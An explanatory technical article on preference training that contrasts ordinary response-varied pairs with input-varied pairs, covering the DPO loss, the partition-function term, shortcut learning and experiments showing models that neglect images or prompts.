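# Preference pairs that vary the input instead of the response

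## Two ways to build a preference pair

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons. Each comparison is usually a response-varied pair, which has two responses to the same context and a label marking one as better. The context is everything the model receives before it responds: instructions, documents, images, judging criteria and earlier conversation. The rarer input-varied pair keeps one response and changes the context, and its label records which of the two contexts the response fits.

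Both kinds run on nearly the same machinery, which researchers built for response-varied pairs.

### Learning from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict text, then trains on example answers until it responds like an assistant. Preference training normally follows. The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect human judgements about pairs of responses, fit a second model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model until its responses score well. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the effect as largely on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify. Comparisons suit this purpose because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't easily write a good one.

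Each record in a preference dataset has three parts: a context x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. To turn such records into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired contests. Every item has a hidden score r, and the gap between two scores fixes the odds:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ in context x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

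Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning, and a response that scores 2 higher has about an 88% chance. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the score of every response to one prompt does not change any predicted preference, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, proves.

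*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes chatbot leaderboards as a good fit for the Bradley-Terry model, with more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 systems. Preference training fits less well, because each item being compared is a prompt together with a response, and it typically appears in only one comparison. That is too few to estimate a separate score for every item, so the score has to come from features of the text. One standard reading of the model also makes assumptions about annotators that need not match how they really disagree. According to Sun and colleagues, it assumes that every response has a single true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the differences between those biases follow a logistic curve.

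A reward model is a neural network that supplies the scores, commonly a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a context and a response. Developers train it to minimize −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ). Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy made at the start. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

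In 2023 a group at Stanford found a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that under this penalized objective the best attainable language model stands in a fixed mathematical relation to the reward. One can therefore read a reward off the language model itself and skip the separate reward model, along with the reinforcement learning. This implicit reward is

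r̂(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y in context x, and π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's probability for the same response. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts it where the reward model's score used to stand:

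L_DPO = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

averaged over the dataset.

For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.4. Before training, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose training then moves the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1. The implicit rewards become 0.1 × log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.047 and 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) ≈ −0.139, the gap between them is about 0.186, and the loss falls to about 0.605. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger effect for pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks in the wrong order.

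That is the effect of a single pair. Over a whole training run, the loss constrains only the gap between the two responses, so a model can reduce the loss while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's falls further. Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO whose practical effect nobody has established.

DPO became popular because it takes fewer computing resources than classic RLHF. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO keeps two models in memory during training, compared with four for classic RLHF, but performs worse on prompts unlike the training data. In the September 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert rates DPO and its relatives slightly below reinforcement learning in quality but says they are still widely used. Most pairs are now machine-generated, though each still has one prompt and two responses.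 For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly released models of 2025, developers took the preferred responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion.

### Rows and columns

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long the refund period is, and the chatbot has the shop's policy document in its context. Document A sets the period at 30 days, and document B is identical except that it sets the period at 14 days. The two possible responses are "30 days" and "14 days", so there are four combinations of document and response.

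| | Response: "30 days" | Response: "14 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Context: document A (30-day period) | right | wrong |
| Context: document B (14-day period) | wrong | right |

A response-varied pair compares two cells in the same row of the table. With document A in the context, "30 days" is better than "14 days". An input-varied pair compares two cells in the same column. For example, "30 days" fits document A better than it fits document B. The table holds four pairs, one for each row and one for each column. One can call the two documents a symmetric pair of contexts, because each has its own correct response and is therefore preferred in one of the column comparisons.

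The loss for the left-hand column looks just like the DPO loss, with the change in a different place:

L_column = −log σ( r̂(A, "30 days") − r̂(B, "30 days") )

Training changes only the model's probabilities for responses, even though the pair compares two documents and the shop, not the chatbot, picks the document. A step on this loss makes "30 days" more likely when document A is in the context and less likely when document B is. To continue the invented example, suppose the reference model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.5 under either document, and training moves that to 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B. The implicit rewards are then about 0.047 and −0.092, and the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.626.

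The Bradley–Terry model permits column comparisons, since it does not require the two contestants to share a context. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in keeping reward-model comparisons within one prompt, and their theoretical analysis favours comparisons across prompts. Their result is about separate reward models and whole prompt-response pairs, so it suggests that column comparisons are legitimate but does not show that they help. Column comparisons are more complicated in DPO because its normalizing term, the partition function, cancels between two cells in a row but generally not between two cells in a column.

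The differences between the two halves of a pair matter as much as the direction of the comparison. In rows, two independently written responses differ in length, tone, layout and much else, and the label doesn't identify which difference made one response better. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues studied this problem in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They had GPT-4 Turbo lightly revise a weaker model's response, then paired the original with the revision. Of the four datasets they built from the same 32,000 prompts, the lightly revised one gave the strongest results. The equivalent for columns is a minimal edit to the context that changes only the fact or constraint on which the right response depends, such as changing 30 to 14 in the refund policy. Replacing the policy with a page of delivery terms would also make "30 days" wrong, but a model could learn to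 tell those two contexts apart without using the number.

Researchers have altered several parts of the context in this way.

- In work on instructions, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, pair two instructions that differ slightly in some of their constraints, so that each calls for a clearly different response. A request for a product description under fifty words and the same request with a minimum of two hundred would be such a pair.
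- Evidence is the case of the refund documents: the question stays the same and the supplied text changes.
- For images, *mDPO* (2024) keeps the question and the answer and makes the picture the only variable. "Two" is a good answer to "How many dogs are there?" beside one photograph and a bad one beside another.
- The judging criterion can change as well. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduces a dataset in which every criterion has a counterpart that reverses the preference between the same two responses. One of its prompts requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza; a criterion of humour and a criterion of strict essay form could easily pick different winners. Here the fixed thing is a pair of responses, and the verdict on them moves.
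- Social framing is whatever the user reveals about their own opinions, identity or hopes. The customer might add "I'm sure it's 14 days" to a question that comes with document A.

In the social example, the customer's confidence adds a new row to the table, but the correct response in that row is still "30 days". Consistency training is meant for such cases. It teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the unaltered one. A fully context-sensitive model changes its response when a relevant part of the context changes, and keeps it the same when only an irrelevant part does.

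The same layout can also be used for testing. *PairPref*, a benchmark from September 2026, gives an assistant a remembered user preference and a request in two situations, one where the preference should guide the answer and one where the assistant should set it aside. The assistant chooses from the same four replies in both. One follows the preference, one departs from it with an acknowledgment, one departs from it without one, and one answers an unrelated task. Since only the situation changes, an assistant that picks the same reply both times is wrong at least once.

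### Three methods from 2024 that look similar

Early in 2024, three groups proposed changes to DPO that also involve more than one prompt. Their scores are mostly of historical interest, because the groups tested models of 7 to 13 billion parameters that are long out of date, and Lambert judges that the choice among DPO variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. The methods are still easy to confuse with input-varied training, so the table shows the difference.

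Butcher (2024) introduced counterfactual DPO in *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO*. The model answers a plain prompt, such as "Tell me about the capital of France", and a styled version that adds "be concise". DPO then treats the concise answer as preferred and the ordinary answer as rejected, and scores both as responses to the plain prompt. Butcher describes this as fooling DPO. The styled prompt is used only to generate the concise answer, so the comparison is between two cells in the plain prompt's row.

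A variant named Instruction Negation uses the other row. It treats both answers as responses to the styled prompt and prefers the unstyled one. Butcher used it to make a model ignore a request to talk like a pirate. In both variants, the preferred response is the one the model wrote for the other prompt, so training weakens the link between instruction and response, whereas an input-varied pair strengthens it. The model becomes concise without being asked, or stays plain when asked to talk like a pirate. With the refund documents, this would mean rewarding "14 days" under document A.

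The method worked in small tests with 1,000 samples each. A base model named 4.37 people and places per news summary. An instruction to leave them out reduced that to 1.25, and counterfactual training reduced it to 0.20 without any instruction. When the prompt explicitly requested full names, the figure rose to 1.78, and Instruction Negation cut it to 0.32. But a similar attempt to train towards "unbiased" answers slightly worsened the model's score on a bias benchmark and lowered its score on a common-sense benchmark from 81.8% to 61.4%, probably because the base model could not reliably follow such an abstract instruction.

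Joint Preference Optimization can use comparisons between responses to different instructions. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) showed people two instructions, each with its own response, and asked which response answered its instruction better. One example pairs a suggestion to bathe a scratching dog with a refusal to share a chili recipe. Because both the instruction and the response differ, the annotator compares quality across tasks and never sees the same response under two instructions. The loss compares the joint probabilities of each instruction and its response, and it reduces to DPO when the two instructions are identical.

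Annotators could often do this. Even where both responses had won, or both had lost, in ordinary same-prompt comparisons, they gave a decisive verdict 71% of the time. Models trained on both joint and ordinary preferences beat DPO by 5.2 percentage points on summarization and 3.3 on dialogue. The joint method had about twice as many comparisons in that test, but with equal totals it still led on summarization, 71.9% to 67.7%. ChatGPT both supplied the training labels and judged the results, which is a reason to trust the margin less. Bansal and colleagues concede that some combinations make little sense, such as comparing a response about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. In the refund table, their method would compare "30 days" under document A with "14 days" under document B. Both are correct, so a sensible annotator would call it a tie.

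*Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing cells in the same column. It starts from ordinary preference data and compares the winning response to one prompt with the losing responses to other prompts in the same training batch. The loss scores each response with its own prompt. For example, a good explanation of photosynthesis is compared with a poor answer about why plants need sunlight. These cells too usually share neither row nor column. They share a column only when the losing response to one prompt is, word for word, the winning response to another. This happens in the refund case, where "30 days" wins under document A and loses under document B, so the comparison across prompts becomes an input-varied pair.

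Nothing in ordinary preference data makes that coincidence likely. Yin and colleagues did not aim for it, and their stated reasoning runs against it. They suggest that an answer people disliked for one prompt is also less suitable for a related prompt. That is plausible for prompts about photosynthesis and sunlight, but false for prompts about two refund policies that differ in one number. The loss avoids this problem only because it scores every response under its own prompt.

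Yin and colleagues' method gives more weight to pairs whose prompts are close in meaning, according to a separate text-embedding model. On a standard dialogue dataset, with GPT-4 as judge, the weighted version won 78.5% of comparisons against the dataset's own preferred responses, compared with 72.3% for DPO. With equal weights for all prompts, the method won 68.4%, so in this experiment comparing across prompts helped only when similar prompts got more weight. The method ignores any difference between the partition functions of two prompts. They argue that the weighting limits the resulting error, which is small when the prompts are similar and gets little weight when they are not.

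## Why ordinary preference pairs can leave the context unused

A context-sensitive model must give a different response when the context changes in a relevant way, and an equivalent response when the change is irrelevant. Let C(x) be the set of correct responses to context x. A change from x to x′ is relevant if C(x) and C(x′) have no response in common, and irrelevant if they are the same set. Many real changes fall in between, because some responses stay correct and others do not.

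In the refund case, changing the period from 30 days to 14 is relevant, and changing the shop's postal address is not. A chatbot should respond to the first change and ignore the second, and doing only one of these is easy. A chatbot that always answers "30 days" ignores every irrelevant change, and one that gives a new answer after every edit responds to every relevant one. Answers can also change and still be wrong, as when a chatbot answers "60 days" under document A and "7 days" under document B. Most tests therefore require the correct response to each context, which is stricter than requiring different responses.

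Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, built a set of training images that includes both changes that affect the answer and changes that don't. Each image is a plot of labelled points, with a question such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" In some pairs of plots, the lowest point moves sideways, for example from x = −1 to x = 6, so the answer changes. In others, a different point becomes the lowest. In a third group, the plot changes but the answer stays the same. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, put a similar distinction into the training objective, which rewards a model for changing its predictions when a mask hides parts of an image and for keeping them when noise merely degrades it.

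### A rule that never reads the context

Ordinary response-varied pairs need not teach either half. Suppose a shop trains its chatbot on these three:

| Context | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Document A (30-day refunds) | "30 days, counted from delivery. Keep the receipt." | "14 days." |
| Document B (14-day refunds) | "14 days, counted from delivery. Keep the receipt." | "30 days." |
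| Delivery terms (free from £50) | "Yes, if your order comes to £50 or more." | "Yes, always." |

Every label is right, but a rule that ignores the documents and awards a third of a point per word also ranks all three pairs correctly. In the first two pairs, the preferred response has eight words and the rejected one has two, so the gap is 2 points and the Bradley–Terry probability is about 88%. A rule that rewarded cautious extras like "keep the receipt" would do nearly as well. But if the shop then paired document A with a long "14 days" answer and a short "30 days" answer, the length rule would pick the wrong one.

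Length is a shortcut here, a feature that predicts the training label but is not what the label is about. This shortcut produces an unconditional preference, the term *mDPO* introduced for a learned preference that ignores part or all of the context.

Once the model has learned a shortcut, training does little to replace it. The gradient pushing a pair's two scores apart has size 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.12 when the gap reaches 2. By then the loss on that pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.127, so using the document could lower it by at most another 0.127.

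Comparisons between responses can force a model to use the document if the same two responses appear under both documents with opposite labels. A rule that ignores the document would then have to score "30 days" both above and below "14 days". Ordinary datasets seldom contain such reversals, because each prompt usually comes with its own two responses. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) says that in preference data about images, those responses often differ in wording and style, not in any meaningful visual detail.

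The problem extends beyond length and images. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) interprets the evidence as showing that networks weight each kind of input by how well it predicts the training target. In question answering, typical answers to the question predict the target better than the picture does, so the network ignores the picture. In speech tasks, the transcript predicts the label, so the network ignores the voice. In robot-manipulation data, the image predicts the instruction, so the network ignores the language instead.

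Ye and colleagues tested this kind of account. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on their plots, rewarding correct and properly formatted answers. Thirty training steps raised its accuracy at finding and reading the right point in new and denser plots by 32.3 percentage points. They then repeated the training with the same images and reward, but added a caption to each prompt from which the model could get the answer. The model still earned its reward, but it learned much less from the images when it could answer without them. In tests with images alone, its accuracy had risen by only 12.0 points.

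### Three tests that take the context away

*mDPO* tested for unconditional preferences by removing the images from the training data. It ran DPO on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, using 10,000 preference pairs about images, once with the images and once without. The models were evaluated on MMHalBench, a benchmark for hallucinations about images, with GPT-4 grading responses from 0 to 6. Ordinary DPO raised the model's score from 2.11 to 2.28, and DPO without images did about as well, or slightly better.

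So the model did not need the pictures to learn what it did from DPO. The gain was only 0.17 points on a six-point scale, and the experiment can't show how a more successful training run would use images. But two of the group's other results support the same conclusion. Adding more preference data did not consistently improve DPO's results. On a second model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, DPO lowered the score from 2.19 to 2.14 and raised the share of responses with hallucinations from 57% to 65%. To address this, the group added a comparison between two images.

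Before training a vision-language model on matched pairs of images, Wu and colleagues measured its perplexity on captions. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability. They gave the model each caption with the matching picture, a mismatched picture, or no picture. A caption about a dog, for example, might come with a picture of a dog, a picture of a cat, or neither. Across 1,000 examples from CounterCurate, a collection of paired images, average perplexity was lowest with no picture and highest with the matching one, although one would expect the matching picture to make the caption easiest to predict.

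The low figure without a picture doesn't by itself show that the model uses pictures poorly. A photograph introduces dozens of details and a short caption mentions one or two, so a picture might well make any particular caption less predictable. The order of the two pictures is stronger evidence, because both introduce about the same amount of detail and only one fits the caption. Since the model had not yet had preference training, the result doesn't show that preference pairs cause the neglect. It does suggest that preference training often starts from a model that already makes poor use of pictures. DPO on response-varied pairs includes nothing aimed at correcting that.

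In the third experiment, which uses text, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested reward models that score worked solutions to mathematics problems (*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*). A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the one the reward model scored highest became the answer. The researchers then repeated the selection after deleting the question from the reward model's input, and again after replacing it with the question from a different problem. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, with 16 candidate solutions per problem for the Skywork rows and 8 for the Llama rows.

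| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scores the outcome | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the smaller Skywork model lost 0.4 of the 2.1 points that selection had added, and the outcome-scoring Llama model lost 3.0 of 10.4, so both kept most of the benefit. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly score solutions on coherence, and that the problem statement matters less than people assume.

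The last column complicates that conclusion. With the wrong question, both Llama reward models chose worse solutions than no selection at all, so they cannot have been ignoring the question. Changing only the numbers in a question also changed the scores more than deleting the question did, probably because a worked solution usually restates the numbers and the goal, so deletion removes less information than it seems to. Deleting the question shows whether the response alone is enough for a good ranking, but testing whether a model uses the context it has requires a context that conflicts with the response. These reward models were trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect, not on preference pairs, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference training.

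### The same faults in newer models

In 2026 several groups repeated the no-image experiment using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, now a standard way to train reasoning. Ye and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems, one with the real diagrams, one with captions made from them, one with no images, and one with plain grey rectangles. They then tested all four with real diagrams. Before training, the model scored 17.5%. Training with real diagrams added 23.8 points, training with no images added 13.7, and training with grey rectangles added 12.5, about half the full gain. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, grey rectangles produced 78% of the gain from real diagrams. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) also reports large gains from blind training on physics and mathematics benchmarks. It attributes them mainly to the remaining text, because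 the gains shrank as the researchers deleted more of it.

A model can learn without images and still use them later. When Ye and colleagues removed the diagrams from the test, none of the four versions beat the starting model by more than 5 points, so the improvement depended on images even though the model had not learned it from them. In a more extreme result from Gao and colleagues, one model trained with reinforcement learning lost almost nothing when tested without images, and another improved by 3.5% on the MathVista benchmark.

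Part of that disagreement probably comes from differences in how much of each test a model can answer without the images. Ye and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-3B keeps 66% of its above-chance accuracy on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse when the images are removed, but 27% on BLINK. Wu and colleagues put the benefit of images on ScienceQA at only about 4%. If a model can answer most of a benchmark from the text, its score is weak evidence of whether it uses the images.

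Scores can also rise while grounding gets worse. Grounding means basing a response on the supplied evidence or image instead of on prior expectation. In two longer runs with real diagrams, Ye and colleagues found that the geometry score rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%. Over the same 400 steps, the model's accuracy at locating a named point in both plots of a pair fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

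In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) asked each of nine open-weight models 1,000 questions with a black rectangle in place of the picture. Molmo2-4B invented an answer 99.4% of the time and Pixtral-12B 91.0%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 45.8% of the time, and its successors Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B only 4.7% and 1.1%. Accuracy with real pictures was of little use in predicting this, since Molmo2-4B scored 71.3% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 72.1%. Larger models were not reliably better. Llama-3.2-Vision invented answers 45.8% of the time at 11 billion parameters and 76.4% at 90 billion. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in Qwen's later training explains its improvement, but they cannot separate the effect of that change from the effects of others made between generations.

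A simple classifier could distinguish real pictures from black ones with at least 99% accuracy using each model's internal activations. Failure to detect the black rectangle is therefore a poor explanation for the invented details, since the information was present in the activations but did not determine the response. A black rectangle is an easy test, and a model that refuses to describe one may still misread a real photograph.

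Hong and Quan then tried to repair Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO, using pairs that are a clear example of an unconditional preference. In each of the 3,087 pairs, the preferred response was the one the model had given with the real picture, and the rejected response was the one it had given with a black rectangle. After training, the model invented answers about black rectangles 99.7% of the time, up from 45.8%, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 1.0 point. Many of the rejected responses were probably refusals, because Hong and Quan had picked the training samples with an early version of their test that misclassified refusals as invented answers. In the main evaluation, about two-thirds of the cases that version flagged for this model were refusals. The model learned to answer whether it was shown a photograph or a black rectangle, even though it should refuse when shown a black rectangle.

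Recent reward models for text do use the prompt, though unevenly. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." Responses that had originally answered the same prompt still received similar scores, so the similarity must come from the responses themselves. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as judges, the degree of this clustering barely changed. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating nearly vanished. With the real prompts it had been at least 0.40 for every scoring model and as high as 0.58, and with the fixed instruction no model exceeded 0.15 and the lowest was −0.03. The models had therefore relied on the prompt for much of what made their scores useful across prompts.

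Harder tests change the context so that a different response should win. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs each of four responses in different styles with a prompt written to suit it, such as a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or for an explanation that teenagers can follow. Two recent Skywork-Reward-V2 models averaged 70.0 and 68.0 out of 100, and an older Skywork model averaged 64.7.

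*Omni-Reward* (2025) isolates the part of a judge's preference that doesn't depend on the criterion. It first records which response the judge prefers without a criterion, then supplies one. When the criterion went against the judge's default preference, accuracy was 26.3% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced both, but the same test can be used on any judge.

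### Why two separate scores mislead

Suppose a model answers 100 questions under one set of documents and the same 100 under an edited set, and gets 80% right each time. If it failed on the same 20 questions both times, it handled 80 pairs completely. If it failed on 20 questions under the first set and a different 20 under the second, it handled only 60. In general, with accuracies a and b, the joint accuracy lies within these limits:

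max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ joint accuracy ≤ min(a, b)

A real model can score at either end of the range. One model might understand the documents but find 20 of the questions too hard in any version. It would score 80% with each set of documents and 80% jointly. Another might use the documents for 60 questions and give whatever answer seems most usual for the other 40. If that answer is right under the first set for 20 of them and under the second set for the other 20, this model also scores 80% with each set, but 60% jointly. Someone who saw only the separate scores would think the two models were equally good at using documents.

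If the errors on the two sets were independent, the joint accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so a joint accuracy below 80% does not prove that the model ignores the context. A joint accuracy clearly below the product of the two accuracies is stronger evidence, because it means the model tends to be wrong under one context when it is right under the other, as happens when it gives the same answer to both.

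Ye and colleagues use joint accuracy, which they call "pair accuracy". They prove that a model scores zero on it if the model's answer does not depend on the image, the model always gives its most probable answer, and the two images have no correct answer in common. The same model could score 50% when tested on the images one at a time.

When the change to the context is irrelevant, a model can get both members of the pair right every time by ignoring the altered part. A high joint score on these pairs therefore shows only that the model is stable under such changes. Averaging these pairs with pairs whose change is relevant would let a model that ignores both kinds of change offset its low score on the relevant ones with a high score on the irrelevant ones.

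### Paired inputs before preference training

Researchers in visual question answering had this problem well before DPO. Their models could often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, a model could answer "yellow" when asked the color of a banana, because most bananas in photographs are yellow. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal et al., 2017) balanced the data by pairing a question with two similar images that have different answers. A model that relied on the question alone would then get one of the two wrong.

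Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton did the equivalent for text in 2019. They asked people to edit film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment, then trained classifiers on the combined set of originals and edits, called counterfactually augmented data. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues applied the idea to testing with contrast sets, in which experts make small changes to a test item that usually change its correct label. They also reported joint accuracy, here how often a model got every item in a set right. By the time of *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), researchers had applied such edits to question answering, to fairness and to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

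This earlier work used labels rather than preferences, and each input had its own correct answer. The data paired the inputs, but the classifier trained on each one separately, so the loss function never compared two inputs. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* (2021) gives the usual reasoning that minimal pairs should weaken spurious correlations and leave the features that determine the answer. If the word "horror" occurs mostly in negative reviews, a classifier may learn to treat it as evidence of a negative label. After the editing, the word occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it no longer predicts the label.

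The same mechanism can make a classifier disregard useful features. Suppose editors turn a positive review into a negative one by swapping "wonderful" for "dreadful" but leave "I would happily watch it again" in place. That sentence is real evidence of a good review, yet it now appears under both labels, so a classifier learns to disregard it just as it disregards "horror". *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) proves, for a simplified model, that editing only a small subset of the relevant features can give a higher test error than adding no edited data. It recommends more varied edits, since people who write them tend to use a few simple patterns.

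A shop that edited only the number of days in its refund policy would run the same risk. Its chatbot could learn to find the number and ignore a clause that excludes sale items, because that clause would be identical in both documents whichever answer was right. But varied edits are harder to produce. For question answering, *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* notes that an edited question may rest on a false premise or have no answer, and that knowing what to change takes background knowledge.

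After 100 steps of training on coordinate plots, a recent 7-billion-parameter model trained by Ye and colleagues had improved on types of question it had never trained on. Its pair accuracy rose from 76.8% to 94.8% on a separately built set of coordinate plots, but changed by at most 5.3 points on two other sets of paired images, which tested reading marked plots and tables in different visual formats.

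In a shorter comparison of training mixtures, training only on the plots lowered a model's score on ordinary image questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. A model trained on one part plots and two parts ordinary questions scored 51.9% and still gained more than 80% of the improvement in finding the right point.

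## What a comparison between two inputs can and cannot say

The column loss for the two refund documents takes its form from DPO. But as Yin and colleagues note, DPO defines its loss only for two responses to the same prompt, which matters because of the partition function.

### Where the extra term comes from

The penalized objective behind RLHF trades reward against drift from the reference model. For a single context x, the task is to choose the response probabilities π(y | x) that maximize

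E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where r is the true reward and E is an average over responses drawn from π. The probabilities must also sum to 1. The derivation in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) adds a multiplier η for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

r(x, y) − β · ( log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + 1 ) + η = 0

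Both β and η are the same for every response to x. Solving for π therefore gives the reference probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by whatever number makes the total equal 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

That number is the partition function, Z(x). The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it exactly for a language model. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the true reward in terms of the best model's implicit reward:

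r(x, y) = r̂(x, y) + β log Z(x)

An ordinary pair subtracts two of these expressions with the same x, so β log Z(x) drops out:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)

An input-varied pair subtracts two expressions with different contexts, and something remains:

r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y) = r̂(x₁, y) − r̂(x₂, y) + β log( Z(x₁)/Z(x₂) )

Methods that compare contexts usually apply the DPO loss without the last term. Two papers on images derive the term and object to its omission: *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026).

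*Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) treats β log Z(x) as the value of the prompt, V(x). V(x) is a kind of average of the rewards that the reference model's responses would earn, weighted toward the high ones. It approaches the plain average as β grows and the reward of the best response as β shrinks. The implicit reward is then r − V, the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the value of its own prompt. In the refund table, V is the same for two responses in a row but differs between the two cells of a column.

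### Fit mixed with overall quality

Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives "30 days" and "14 days" a probability of one half each under either refund document. Suppose also that the true rewards are as follows.

| True reward | "30 days" | "14 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Document A (30-day period) | 2 | 0 |
| Document B (14-day period) | c | 2 + c |

The constant c is added to the score of every response to document B. Perhaps the customers in those conversations are friendlier, so raters mark everything a little higher.

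Under document A, Z is (e² + 1)/2, or about 4.19, and the best model answers "30 days" 88% of the time. Under document B, the bonus multiplies every term in the sum by e^c, so Z is e^c times as large. Normalizing the probabilities cancels this factor, so the best model answers "30 days" 12% of the time whatever c is. The implicit rewards of "30 days" are log(0.88/0.5) ≈ 0.57 under A and log(0.12/0.5) ≈ −1.43 under B. They differ by 2 for every c, although the true rewards differ by 2 − c.

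| Bonus c | True gap for "30 days", A minus B | Chance that a rater prefers it under A | Implicit gap of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | 5% | 2 |

With a bonus of 5, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model would nearly always prefer "30 days" under document B, even though they know it is false there. They compare total reward, which includes how good responses to B are in general. A label that marks a response as better under A therefore reflects both the response's fit to A and the overall quality of responses to each document.

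Even a small bonus makes the model worse if a developer trains on such labels with the uncorrected loss. With c = 1, the raters' choices correspond to a gap of 1 for "30 days" and 3 for "14 days". The model that reproduces those gaps answers "30 days" 97% of the time under A, but also 36% of the time under B, three times the best model's rate. As c approaches 2, the fitted model answers "30 days" almost always under both documents. When c is 2 or more, no set of probabilities can match the labels.

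More response-varied data would not help find c, because adding a constant to every score in a row changes no preference within that row. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* shows that a model determines its reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt, so the trained model does not determine c either.

The problem goes away if the label records only which input the response fits better. A minimal edit produces such a label, because the researcher knows which version of the document makes the answer "30 days" wrong and doesn't have to ask anyone which conversation is better.

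### Using all four cells

Another way to remove the partition function is to use both documents and both responses at once. Write h₁₂ for the implicit reward of the second response in the first context, and so on. The double difference adds the two matched cells and subtracts the two mismatched ones:

D = h₁₁ + h₂₂ − h₁₂ − h₂₁

Replacing the implicit rewards in D with true rewards adds β log Z(x₁) through the first cell and subtracts it through the third. It also adds β log Z(x₂) through the second cell and subtracts it through the fourth. Both terms cancel, so D is the same for implicit and true rewards. In the worked example, D = 2 + (2 + c) − 0 − c = 4 for every c.

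The same four numbers can be grouped by row or by column:

D = (h₁₁ − h₁₂) + (h₂₂ − h₂₁) = (h₁₁ − h₂₁) + (h₂₂ − h₁₂)

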